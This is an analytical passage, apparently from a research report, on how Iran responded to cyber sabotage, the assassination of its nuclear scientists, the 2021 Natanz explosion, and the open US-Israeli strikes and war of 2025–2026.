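The protests and the discovery of Stuxnet were only a year apart, so timing alone is not enough to show which view is right. Records of spending and recruitment would help. If Iran's hacking budget was already rising steeply after June 2009 and continued to rise at the same rate through 2011, the skeptics are right. A jump after the summer of 2010, especially in money for attacks on foreign industry, would be evidence against them. The orders that set up the cybercorps and the contracts of the two companies named in the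 indictment would show what Iran wanted the hackers to do.

North Korea, a rough comparison, also built a force capable of wiping a company's computers. American officials say it used that force against Sony Pictures in November 2014 over a film that depicted the killing of its leader. No one is known to have broken North Korean centrifuges with malware. A weak state with powerful enemies can evidently find such a force worth having without having suffered an attack like Stuxnet, because hacking is cheap and easy to deny. Sabotage more plausibly affected when Iran used its hackers and what they attacked than whether it built the force at all. The case for this is strongest for the attacks on the banks, where the NSA had intercepts, and for the disk-wiping at Aramco, because Iran's own oil ministry had just been attacked in the same way.

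## Iran's answers to the killing of its nuclear scientists, 2010 to 2021

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four men connected with Iran's nuclear work and wounded a fifth. In November 2020, a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's former nuclear weapons program. Iran could not present these deaths as engineering failures, and it blamed Israel and often the United States. Iranian agents then allegedly attacked Israelis abroad, Iranian courts sentenced accused spies to death, and parliament ordered an expansion of the nuclear program. The expansion is well documented, but much of it was a response to sanctions.

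### The victims and the suspects

The dates and jobs below come mostly from a timeline by USIP.

| Date | Target | Work | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2010 | Masoud Ali Mohammadi | Physics professor, Tehran University | Killed by a bomb on a motorcycle |
| November 29, 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear engineer | Killed by a bomb on his way to work |
| November 29, 2010 | Fereydoon Abbasi | Specialist in isotope separation, adviser to the defense ministry | Wounded by a separate bomb |
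| July 23, 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Electrical engineer at a security research facility | Shot by two men on a motorcycle |
| January 11, 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Supervisor at the Natanz enrichment plant | Killed by a magnetic bomb on his car |
| November 27, 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Head of a military research organization | Shot on a road east of Tehran |

Some lists also include Ardeshire Hassanpour, a physicist at the Isfahan uranium plant who died in January 2007, reportedly of gas poisoning. His death may have been an industrial accident.

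Not all of these men were central to the program. Iran described Ali Mohammadi as a nuclear scientist but said he did not work for its atomic energy agency. Iran at first denied that Rezaeinejad had any nuclear role, though a former UN inspector alleged that he worked on the high-voltage switches that trigger a warhead's explosives. *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets* (Tobey, 2012) reports that the head of Iran's nuclear program later confirmed Rezaeinejad's connection to it. Of the five who died, only Ahmadi Roshan is known to have worked at an enrichment plant.

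No government has claimed any of the attacks in the table. Iran accused Israel, the United States and Britain of the early ones, and all three denied it. Iran's evidence comes largely from trials of accused agents, which outsiders could not check. A Middle East Quarterly review of the book *Target Tehran* identifies Meir Dagan, then head of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, as the man who started the agency's covert campaign against the program. The evidence of Israeli responsibility is strongest for the killing of Fakhrizadeh. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had named him in a 2018 speech and told the audience to remember the name. After his death, unnamed American officials told the New York Times that Israel was responsible, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law*.

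### Attacks on Israelis abroad

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the killings a crime against humanity but at first said that Iran "is not going to retaliate." RealClearWorld's *The Risks of Covert Warfare Between Israel & Iran* (2011) found that Iran had so far held back. The article suggested that Iran may have suspected its enemies of trying to provoke it to gain a pretext for a larger attack.

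Three incidents in two days of February 2012 changed that impression. On February 13, a bomb in New Delhi wounded Tal Yehoshua Koren, the wife of an Israeli diplomat, along with her driver and two people in another vehicle. The same day, Georgian authorities foiled an attack on Israeli officials in Tbilisi, and on February 14 explosives went off in Bangkok in the hands of a suspected Iranian bomb maker. The Washington Times (2012) noted that the Delhi bombing closely resembled the killing of Ahmadi Roshan 33 days earlier. In both cases, a motorcyclist attached a bomb to the victim's car with magnets.

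Police evidence dates the planning well before Ahmadi Roshan's death, although the resemblance suggests a direct reply to it. According to the Iran Times, investigators believed that the bomber, Houshang Afshar Irani, had made preparations in India in April and May 2011. Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, cites a police report that members of the Revolutionary Guards had discussed the plan with an Indian journalist in January 2011. If the report is right, Iran began preparing a year before Ahmadi Roshan died, though his death may have influenced the method or the date. The bombings of Shahriari and Abbasi in November 2010 fit the timing better, since they came less than two months before the reported discussions.

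The Delhi police had a cellphone used in the planning, and traces of explosive from the ceiling of Irani's hotel room that matched the bomb. They also found that he had been in touch with an Iranian arrested in Malaysia over the Bangkok blasts, as Dawn reported. However, Inter Press Service's *Israeli Embassy Car Bombing Topics* collects articles accusing the Delhi police unit of a history of falsifying evidence. Indian officials told the Los Angeles Times (2012) in March that the police had found no conclusive link to the Iranian government, which denied any part in the attack. India had a reason to be cautious about blaming Iran, which supplied about 12 percent of its oil, but its investigators later implicated the Revolutionary Guards in a report to the court. The contacts among Iranian suspects in different countries make it likely that Iran directed the attack, even without some of the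 forensic evidence.

The motive is harder to establish, because Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah had its own reason to kill Israelis. A car bomb in Damascus had killed its military chief, Imad Mughniyeh, in February 2008, almost exactly four years before the Delhi attack. Brookings judged that the bombing was probably more than revenge for Mughniyeh and pointed to the killing of the scientists as another motive. But Hezbollah, with Iranian help, had been trying to avenge him since a failed plot in Azerbaijan in May 2008, 20 months before the first killing in the table, so some attacks on Israelis abroad would have happened without any assassinations in Tehran.

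The assassinations may have changed who carried out Iran's attacks abroad. The analyst Matthew Levitt, writing for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports that Israeli intelligence officials believed Iran reached two conclusions after Ali Mohammadi's death. Hezbollah had to rebuild its foreign operations, and the Quds Force, the branch of the Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad, would send its own men instead of relying on Hezbollah. By this account, the damage to Iran's prestige troubled its leaders more than the loss of the scientists. Levitt checked the account with American and European officials, but it came from Israel, which was a party to the conflict. It is consistent with the attacks of February 2012, in which the main suspects were Iranians.

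Levitt's *Hizballah and the Qods Force in Iran's Shadow War with the West* also counts among these operations a plot to kill the Saudi ambassador at a Washington restaurant. An Iranian-American car salesman pleaded guilty in October 2012. A RealClearWorld article had called the plot too clumsy to be Iran's. The plea only partly resolves that doubt, because a guilty plea does not necessarily clarify the motive.

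Most of these operations failed, and none of the three in February 2012 killed anyone. The exception was a bus bombing that July in Burgas, Bulgaria, which killed five Israeli tourists and the driver. Bulgaria blamed Hezbollah, and Levitt's Israeli sources said the Quds Force had instructed the group to attack Israeli tourists as part of the wider campaign against the West. Burgas may therefore have been the deadliest consequence of the killings in Tehran, though it also served Hezbollah's own revenge.

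Iran threatened revenge for Fakhrizadeh too. Khamenei promised "definitive punishment," and President Hassan Rouhani said Iran would respond in due course. Two months later a small bomb exploded outside the Israeli embassy in New Delhi and hurt nobody. *India Believes Iranian Quds Force Behind Bomb at Israeli Embassy in Delhi* (Kerstein, 2021) reported that Indian counterterrorism agencies had concluded that a local cell planted it for the Quds Force. Iran denied involvement. If this was Iran's retaliation, it was mild for the killing of the country's best-known nuclear scientist. Rouhani was then waiting for a new American president, Joe Biden, who had promised to rejoin the 2015 nuclear deal if Iran complied with it, and a deadly attack could have kept the United States from rejoining.

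### Trials, bodyguards and recruitment

In January 2011 Iran arrested ten of its citizens over the killing of Ali Mohammadi and accused them of working for Mossad. It executed one of them, Majid Jamali Fashi, in 2012. In October 2017 a court sentenced another man to death for allegedly giving Mossad information on about 30 people in research, military and nuclear work, including Ali Mohammadi and Shahriari. Whether or not the charges were true, Iran evidently believed that the attackers had help from inside the country, but it failed to stop them. Fakhrizadeh had bodyguards with him when he was killed, but they could not shoot the gunman, who was operating the gun remotely.

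Iran also voiced suspicion of the inspectors. In 2011 it put Abbasi, who had survived the bombing, in charge of its atomic energy agency. That September he told the IAEA's annual conference that UN and European sanctions documents had made scientists' names and addresses public, and he urged the IAEA to "clear its name." He offered no evidence that the IAEA had helped the killers, but his complaint gave Iran an argument for keeping inspectors away from its staff. Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, considered this one of the main drawbacks of assassination. Inspectors need to know who does what in a program and to interview them, and a government can now answer that identifying these people puts their lives at risk.

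Claims about how the killings affected recruitment are mostly guesswork. Fear may have kept some scientists out of nuclear work or led them to leave it quietly. The government tried to turn the dead into martyrs, and by 2014 it was displaying their wrecked cars on the grounds of a Tehran museum. Hecker and Milani point out in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that these scientists also faced imprisonment by their own government. A physicist who wanted to leave a sensitive project therefore had reason to fear both the assassins and the government. Records of resignations and applications would settle whether the killings deterred anyone, but Iran has not released them. The program still kept enough staff to expand in 2010 and 2011, and again in 2021.

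### Whether the campaign led to the 2015 deal

The nuclear deal of July 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is the best evidence that pressure made Iran back down. Iran agreed to limit enrichment to 3.67 percent, its stock of enriched uranium to about 202 kilograms, and the centrifuges running at Natanz to 5,060, all of the oldest type. In return, other governments lifted sanctions. When the deal took effect in 2016, Iran would have needed at least a year to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb.

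The timing does not suggest that the assassinations made Iran give in. The killings stopped in January 2012, 17 months before Iranians elected Rouhani and 22 months before the interim agreement of November 2013. Iran could not know that the killings had stopped, so the threat may have lingered, but its leaders made no visible concession while scientists were being killed.

The deal's terms suggest that Iran wanted relief from sanctions above all. The only help it obtained against sabotage was an offer of training and workshops on protecting its nuclear sites. Iran's later conduct also suggests that sanctions mattered more to it than sabotage. In January 2018 Mossad agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and stole tens of thousands of pages of nuclear records, and Iran stayed within the deal. In May the United States withdrew and began to reimpose sanctions. Iran waited more than a year, then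 raised enrichment to about 4.5 percent in July 2019. At that point nobody had killed an Iranian nuclear scientist for more than seven years, and the explosions at Natanz had not begun.

Rouhani's election made agreement easier. He replaced Abbasi as head of the atomic energy agency with Ali Akbar Salehi, who later helped negotiate the technical terms. But American and Iranian officials had already met secretly in Oman under Rouhani's predecessor, Ahmadinejad, so Khamenei was willing to explore a deal before Rouhani took office. The United States had also accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. Without that concession, sanctions or a new president would probably not have been enough.

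A better argument for the covert campaign is that it gave sanctions time to work. The European oil embargo took effect only in mid-2012, and if Iran had been a year or two further ahead by then, Israel might have bombed it before negotiations could start. This argument depends on how long the delay was. A delay of one and a half to two years, the American estimate for the sabotage of Natanz, would cover most of the time between 2010 and the embargo, but a delay of a few months would not. No comparable estimate exists for the killings.

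How much time the killings gained also depends on whether Iran was in a hurry to build a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran's nuclear strategy, argues that Iran halted its dedicated weapons program in 2003, under international pressure and the risk of attack, and then turned to hedging, which means keeping the ability to build a bomb without building one. If that is right, Iran was held back less by a lack of engineers than by not having decided to build a bomb, and slowing its engineers gained less time than it appears. The study says the 2015 deal was arguably hedging too, since Iran gave up most of its capacity to build a bomb quickly but kept its centrifuges and its knowledge. Iran made large concessions in the deal, mainly for economic reasons, but it could reverse them.

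### The law of December 2020

The second round of sabotage began with an explosion on July 2, 2020, at a factory at Natanz that assembled advanced centrifuges. Iran's atomic energy agency admitted the damage might slow its work on the newer machines. Five months later, days after Fakhrizadeh's death, parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent and threatening to restrict inspections. *Iran Moves to Increase Uranium Enrichment and Bar Nuclear Inspectors* (Fassihi and Sanger, 2020) reported the law as a response to the assassination.

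Legislators had proposed the bill on November 2, which was 25 days before Fakhrizadeh died. Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Propose ‘Strategic’ Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020) gives the bill's contents, which readers can compare with the translation of the final law in USIP's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*.

| Measure | Bill of November 2 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 20 percent | At least 120 kg a year | At least 120 kg a year |
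| IR-2m centrifuges | 1,000 within three months | 1,000 within three months |
| IR-6 centrifuges | 1,000 by March 2021 | 1,000 within a year |
| Uranium metal plant at Isfahan | Within five months | Within five months |
| Time to lift sanctions before Iran cuts inspections | Three months | Two months |

The bill's main demands hardly changed after the killing, and its timetable for the most advanced centrifuges became looser, but parliament moved it faster. On November 29 parliament voted 232 to 14 to fast-track the bill by giving it "double-urgency" status, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The version it passed allowed one month for sanctions to be lifted, which the Guardian Council, the body of jurists that reviews Iranian laws, extended to two.

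The killing also weakened the bill's opponents. Rouhani called the bill harmful to diplomacy and refused to sign it, so the speaker of parliament had it published without him, according to Yeni Şafak's *Parliament head declares passage of nuclear law in Iran* (2020). Conservatives and hardliners already dominated parliament and might have passed it anyway. But in ordinary times Rouhani, who hoped to revive the nuclear deal, could have delayed the bill for months. He could not do so two days after a national figure was shot dead. The Arms Control Association's judgment that the assassination "likely accelerated" the law fits these events better than the claim that the assassination caused it.

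Iran ranked the causes in a similar way. In a note circulated by the IAEA as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), it named the American withdrawal and the return of sanctions as the root causes. It mentioned Fakhrizadeh's death and the sabotage at Natanz as background, and said it would reverse its steps if the other parties kept their commitments. Iran had an interest in giving this explanation because it wanted sanctions lifted. But the November bill had already cited the other grievances before Fakhrizadeh was killed, along with the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020.

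The law sped up the program. In the quarter before the killing, Iran had produced 338 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, down from 533 in the previous quarter. The Arms Control Association took the drop as a sign that Iran was avoiding steps that could obstruct a return to the deal. In January 2021 Iran began enriching to 20 percent. The Arms Control Association reported that Grossi, the IAEA's head, expected Iran to make about 10 kilograms a month, the pace the law required. A year's quota, enriched further, would supply about half the uranium for one bomb. In February Iran reduced inspectors' access when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

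### Natanz and the move to 60 percent

Iran's next step is much more clearly connected to sabotage. On April 11, 2021, five days after indirect talks with the Biden administration began in Vienna, an explosion cut power to the underground plant at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. The head of parliament's research center said thousands were destroyed. Repairs could take up to nine months, and the plant's output appeared to fall, according to The National's *Iran has enriched uranium to 63% purity, IAEA says*.

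Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 percent and install another 1,000 centrifuges. President Rouhani, who had opposed enrichment to 20 percent four months earlier, told his cabinet, "60% enrichment is an answer to your evilness," as quoted by Euronews (2021). In a letter to the UN secretary-general, published by USIP, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif promised a "significant upward leap" in the program because of the sabotage. By April 17 inspectors had confirmed that production was under way, and Iran declared an initial enrichment level of 55.3 percent, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

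Iran could move so fast because the attack had missed the equipment it needed. It fed uranium already enriched to 5 percent into two cascades of advanced centrifuges in a separate pilot plant above ground. The December law had also required the atomic energy agency to supply any national need for uranium enriched above 20 percent, so parliament had no new decision to make.

The amounts were small at first. Salehi said that Iran was making 9 grams an hour and would cut this to 5. *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), read the decision as a political message that Iran had gone as far as it could without making weapon-grade material. The cut supports this reading, because its purpose seems to have been to let the pilot plant also produce 20 percent-enriched fuel for a research reactor. SIPRI also stressed that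 Iran could easily reverse the move to 60 percent.

Still, 5 grams an hour is about 44 kilograms a year. By Holdren's figures, producing one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium takes about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran's symbolic rate would have provided that in roughly a year, or in about 17 months if Salehi was counting the weight of the hexafluoride gas rather than the uranium in it. Iran had begun this enrichment as a signal, but it built up a stockpile once the talks failed. Inspectors estimated that it had 440.9 kilograms by June 2025, so its average production since April 2021 was more than double Salehi's lower figure of 5 grams an hour.

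Iran escalated but stayed in the negotiations. Zarif said that Iran would not fall into Israel's trap by letting the attack disrupt the talks, and his letter offered to undo all of Iran's steps if the United States lifted its sanctions. Iran had used enrichment as a bargaining tool before, so it might eventually have gone beyond 20 percent even without the explosion. But parliament had no proposal for 60 percent enrichment before it, Iran's leaders immediately linked the decision to the attack, and the president who announced it had recently argued for restraint. Of Iran's responses between 2010 and 2021, this is the best example of sabotage causing Iran to speed up its program.

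### How much killing scientists slows a program

The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have compiled the largest collection of cases, with nearly 100 instances of "scientist targeting" between 1944 and 2025. They count any case in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries have done this, to scientists in nine national programs. In *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, they report that the United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and that since 1950 the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran. They count ten Iranian deaths between 2007 and the war of June 2025, twice as many as the USIP timeline lists.

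They conclude that targeting may delay a program but is unlikely to end one, and that it could increase a government's desire for nuclear weapons. The number of cases does not prove this. Their definition counts threats together with killings, and it includes the Allied and Soviet hunt for German scientists in 1945, which had little in common with a car bomb in Tehran. Attackers also tend to choose governments that already badly want a bomb, so continued effort after an attack is weak evidence that it backfired. Whitlark acknowledged the limits of such a count in a talk at Notre Dame, where she presented an earlier total of 48 killings. According to NDISC's summary, she said that 48 is not many if the method works but a lot if it does not.

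Tobey had reached much the same conclusion in 2012 by considering how a weapons program is organized. Such a program employs hundreds of key people, and a country with enough scientists to attempt a bomb can replace several of them. He thought the US Army would very likely have found another manager for the Manhattan Project if General Leslie Groves had died during the war. Attackers also struggle to identify the right person. In December 1944 the American intelligence officer Moe Berg attended a lecture by Werner Heisenberg in Zurich, carrying a pistol and under orders to shoot him if Germany seemed close to a bomb. Berg heard nothing alarming and let him live. The German program was by then achieving very little, so killing Heisenberg would have gained the Allies little.

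Supporters of assassination reply that some people in a program have more skill and authority than others. A manager who has run a secret program for years knows which designs failed, which suppliers can keep quiet and which colleagues can work together, and much of this may never be written down. Robert Oppenheimer made a similar point about Heisenberg, calling his position in German physics "essentially unique." Tobey himself accepts that even a delay can count as a victory when diplomacy has failed. The argument is stronger for a small or young program than for Iran's in 2020, when thousands of people may have had relevant knowledge.

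For most of the Iranian victims, enrichment figures are not enough to determine whether the killings slowed the nuclear program. Output at Natanz rose during the first round of killings, but only Ahmadi Roshan is known to have worked there. Any importance Rezaeinejad and Fakhrizadeh had was in warhead design. American officials assessed in 2020 that Fakhrizadeh's organization was doing research that could be useful for a weapon, but that Iran was not doing the key work of designing one. Because the government had not restarted that project, killing him could only slow a later attempt.

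Iran eventually moved closer to such an attempt. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* finds that Iran quietly advanced its weapons-related work in 2024, nearly four years after his death. The work may have gone more slowly without him, but others were left to do it. In June 2025 Israel killed at least 14 scientists, whom Jordan and Whitlark describe as his potential successors.

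## Iran after open bombing, June 2025 to December 2026

Israel began openly bombing Iran's nuclear program on June 13, 2025, after nearly two decades of covert sabotage. The United States joined in on June 22, and Iran responded to the Americans with a single salvo of missiles that it announced in advance. Both countries attacked again in February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader. This time, Iran fired on targets across the Persian Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz. No one has seen Iran enrich uranium since June 2025, but inspectors have lost track of enough material for about ten bombs.

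### Twelve days in June

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing began that morning. Over 12 days Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon, though Murphy notes that the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program.

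Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, many of them at home. One was Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived an attack in 2010. The earlier assassinations had removed one man at a time, while the program was mainly enriching uranium. By June 2025 Iran had almost finished that work but still had to design and build a weapon. This depends more on a few specialists, so the 2025 killings may have delayed Iran more than the earlier ones did. Outsiders do not have the staff records to check this. Iran again looked for informers, and in August it executed Rouzbeh Vadi, whom it accused of giving Israel information about one of the dead scientists.

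Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel and killed about 30 people. It was responding to much more than nuclear sabotage, because Israel had also killed its top generals and bombed its missile bases, air defenses and government buildings. The American attack is a cleaner test of how Iran responds to attacks on its nuclear program, because the United States struck only three nuclear sites, all in one night.

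### The strike on Al Udeid

On June 23 Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American air base in the Middle East. American bombers had dropped 14 of their heaviest bombs on Fordow and Natanz (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*), and Iran announced that it had fired one missile for each bomb. It had also given warning. The United States had already moved most of its aircraft, the base's defenders shot down all but one of the missiles, and nobody was hurt. President Donald Trump publicly thanked Iran for the notice and announced a ceasefire within hours.

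Most analysts read the strike as a signal that Iran wanted to stop. Matching the number of bombs let Iran's leaders tell their own public that they had retaliated in equal measure. Giving warning avoided American deaths, which would have put Trump under pressure to strike again. Iran had also given warning in January 2020, when it told Iraq before firing missiles at American troops there in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Those missiles killed no one either, but more than 100 soldiers suffered brain injuries, so a warning does not make such a strike safe.

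Iran could have done more in June 2025 and chose not to, so weakness alone does not explain its restraint. Israel had destroyed many of its missile launchers, but missiles that cannot reach Israel can easily reach Qatar, and eight months later Iran hit targets all over the Gulf. Iran also had the option of closing the Strait of Hormuz, which parliament endorsed on June 22, but the leadership did not do it.

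The signal worked in the short run, as the fighting stopped the next day, but it did not protect Iran from another attack. It may even have made one more likely, if officials in Washington concluded that bombing Iran carried little risk. No public American record confirms that they reasoned this way, but Iran's leaders had good reason to suspect it when they chose their response in 2026.

### How Iran shut out the inspectors

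Within weeks of the ceasefire, Iran passed a law giving its Supreme National Security Council authority over inspections, Iran International reported. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping Israel and the United States, a charge that Grossi "vigorously" rejected, according to The National (2025). By September 2026, they were saying that inspectors would pass secrets to the countries that had attacked Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, also said that the IAEA had no rules for inspecting sites damaged in war and would have to write some first.

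The second complaint is more reasonable than the first. Bombed halls may hold unexploded weapons and leaking uranium gas, and an inspector's report on which machines survived would be very useful to anyone planning another raid. Iran could not give the IAEA that information without risking that its enemies would read it. But Iran's safeguards agreement contains no exemption for bombed sites, just as Syria's contained none for military sites.

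On September 9, 2025, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi agreed with the IAEA on steps to restart inspections. Britain, France and Germany had already begun a 30-day process to restore the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted, citing Iran's violations of the deal. They had offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in and accounted for its uranium. The sanctions returned on September 28, and Iran said it would suspend the inspection agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran's response to the bombing thus led to renewed sanctions, and Iran then restricted inspectors again.

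Iran allowed some inspections after the June 2025 bombing. The Jerusalem Post writes that it has refused access to all of its nuclear sites since then, but in October 2025 Grossi said that his inspectors were working in Iran and "gradually coming back," though not everywhere they should be. They could visit sites that had not been bombed. That access did not last. In July 2026, four months into the second war, the UN's political chief, DiCarlo, told the Security Council that the IAEA had reported no verification in the field under Iran's safeguards agreement (DiCarlo 2026, *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*).

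### The missing uranium

Nobody outside the country has checked Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent since the IAEA estimated it at 440.9 kilograms on the day the bombing began. In October 2025, Israel National News reported, Grossi told a Swiss newspaper that most of the material was still at Isfahan and Fordow, with some at Natanz. In March 2026 he said a significant amount was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

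Bombing is a poor way to destroy such a stock. Iran keeps it as uranium hexafluoride in canisters that would all fit in a few trucks. Even if the attacks had destroyed nine-tenths of the stock, Iran would have 44 kilograms left, just enough for one bomb by Holdren's figures.

Iran has made its uranium harder to reach. In early February 2026, satellite images showed soil covering at least two of the tunnel entrances at Isfahan. The soil would absorb some of a blast and delay soldiers sent to seize the uranium canisters. It would also delay the Iranians, and satellites would probably detect their digging, so burying the entrances suggests that Iran was protecting its uranium and did not expect to use it soon.

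Diplomats believe the new enrichment plant declared on June 12 is in the same tunnels, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its whereabouts were unknown. In a confidential report of November 13, 2026, the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, and that it was "increasingly concerned" at being kept out, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran may still have a place to enrich if the plant already held centrifuges when the war began, but if it was empty, Iran would have lost only a building site there.

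Secrecy also helps Iran bargain. The United States cannot be sure bombing would remove the uranium, so it has a reason to make an offer for it. But the same uncertainty gives an attacker a reason to strike again. Trump said one of his main reasons for going to war in February 2026 was to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons, although he had insisted that the June 2025 strikes "obliterated" the program.

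### Fordow and the deeper sites

Fordow, which lies under about 80 to 90 meters of rock, was Iran's first enrichment plant designed to survive an air raid. This protection limited its size. Iran planned Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with some 50,000 for the main hall at Natanz, which lies just below the surface. Three thousand centrifuges are too few to fuel a power reactor, which makes Fordow hard to explain as a civilian plant, but they are plenty for the last steps toward weapon grade.

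The GBU-57, the American bomb that can reach deepest, weighs about 13.6 metric tons and can penetrate roughly 60 meters before it explodes. The hall at Fordow was nominally too deep for it to reach. The United States dropped 12 of them there, aimed at ventilation shafts, and probably did not need to collapse the hall to damage the centrifuges. Grossi said he expected very significant damage because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration. Shaking can break a spinning rotor, so depth protects running centrifuges much less than it protects uranium stored in canisters.

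The United States fired cruise missiles at Isfahan and did not use its largest bombs there. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, reportedly told senators that the site's tunnels were too deep for those bombs.

Iran's next deep site, Pickaxe Mountain, also began as a response to sabotage. After an above-ground centrifuge factory at Natanz exploded in July 2020, Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside a mountain, and started digging little more than a mile away. Cook estimates that the halls are up to 100 meters down, in granite. FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favors pressure on Iran, says that the site is deeper than Fordow and may be impervious to air strikes. According to FDD, Western intelligence agencies suspect that Iran is building an undeclared enrichment plant there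 as well as the factory.

Work on the underground facility next to Natanz sped up after the June 2025 strikes. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, reported that autumn that Iran might simply be finishing the centrifuge factory as planned, but they found the facility's size and location highly suspicious. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, replied that satellite images could not show what was happening inside and called for inspectors to verify the site, although his government was not letting them in. From February 10, 2026, images showed dump trucks and cement mixers reinforcing two of the tunnel entrances.

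Building this way is slow. Six years after the explosion at Natanz, there is no public evidence that Pickaxe Mountain has started operating. Tunneling also leaves heaps of rock and new roads that satellites can see, so Iran can hide the site's purpose but not its existence. And every hall needs entrances, which an attacker can collapse even when its weapons can't reach the hall.

The United States has also been preparing. On February 27, 2026, a Pentagon agency announced new construction at an underground weapons test site in New Mexico. CNN later linked the work to planning for a possible attack on Iranian nuclear facilities, according to The War Zone's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes*. The United States had still not bombed Pickaxe Mountain when that report appeared.

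### The war of 2026

On February 28, 2026, while the United States and Iran were negotiating over the nuclear program, American and Israeli aircraft carried out hundreds of strikes across Iran. The strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader since 1989, and several other senior officials. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him.

Iran's response was far larger than in 2025. It launched missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states that host them. In the Gulf states, it hit Amazon's data centers among other targets. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain eventually attacked Iran in return. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passed before the war, causing the largest disruption of oil supplies on record.

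Pakistan arranged a two-week ceasefire that began on April 8. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports, but on April 21 Trump extended the truce indefinitely. On June 17 the two presidents signed a memorandum that lifted both blockades and allowed 60 days to settle the final terms. Ten days later the two countries exchanged strikes again over an attack on a cargo ship. They restored the truce on June 28, but it collapsed on July 8 after Iran attacked commercial vessels in the Strait of Hormuz. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts that had paused the fighting without producing a lasting agreement. On August 19 Iran was refusing another ceasefire and demanding a permanent end to the war (Hilotin, *Iran rejects new ceasefire, demands permanent end to conflict*).

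In early December the war was less intense but unresolved. The United States was again enforcing a naval blockade, Iran claimed control of the strait, and a British maritime agency recorded six incidents involving tankers in three days. Araghchi said on December 6 that Iran would still talk, but added, "It was the Americans who bombed the negotiating table" (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026). The June 2025 attack had also come during negotiations, two days before a planned round in Oman. In 2021 Iran had stayed in talks after the explosion at Natanz, partly because it expected sanctions relief. After two attacks during negotiations, it has less reason to believe concessions would make it safer.

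### Why the nuclear strikes do not explain the response

It is tempting to read the closing of Hormuz as the price of bombing a nuclear program. The comparison with 2025 suggests otherwise.

| | June 2025 | From February 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's known enrichment plants at the start | Working | Already wrecked |
| Supreme leader | Survived | Killed in the opening strikes |
| American targets | Three nuclear sites | Leaders, military and government targets across the country |
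| Iran's strikes on Gulf states | 14 missiles at one base, with warning | Missiles and drones at many targets over months |
| Strait of Hormuz | Open | Closed, with partial and brief reopenings |

Iran did far more damage in the 2026 war than in the 2025 war, even though it lost far more of its nuclear program in 2025. The attackers' aims had changed. American officials gave several reasons for the 2026 war, including regime change, the nuclear program, the killing of thousands of Iranian protesters that winter, and control of Iran's oil and gas. A government that expects its enemies to overthrow it whatever it does has little reason to limit its response.

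Other things had also changed. Iran had tried a token reply in 2025, and its enemies had attacked again. The men who had chosen restraint were dead or had lost influence, and Iran's military plans called for local commanders to keep fighting without orders from the capital, which makes a limited salvo harder to arrange. Any of these changes could have produced a larger response even if the attackers had aimed only at nuclear sites, and two wars are too few to separate their effects.

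The nuclear program was still one of the reasons for the attack. The bombing of June 2025 left the uranium in place and ended most inspections, so the attackers were more worried about Iran's intentions and knew less about its activities. That limited strike did not settle the dispute that had led to it, and a much wider war followed within nine months.

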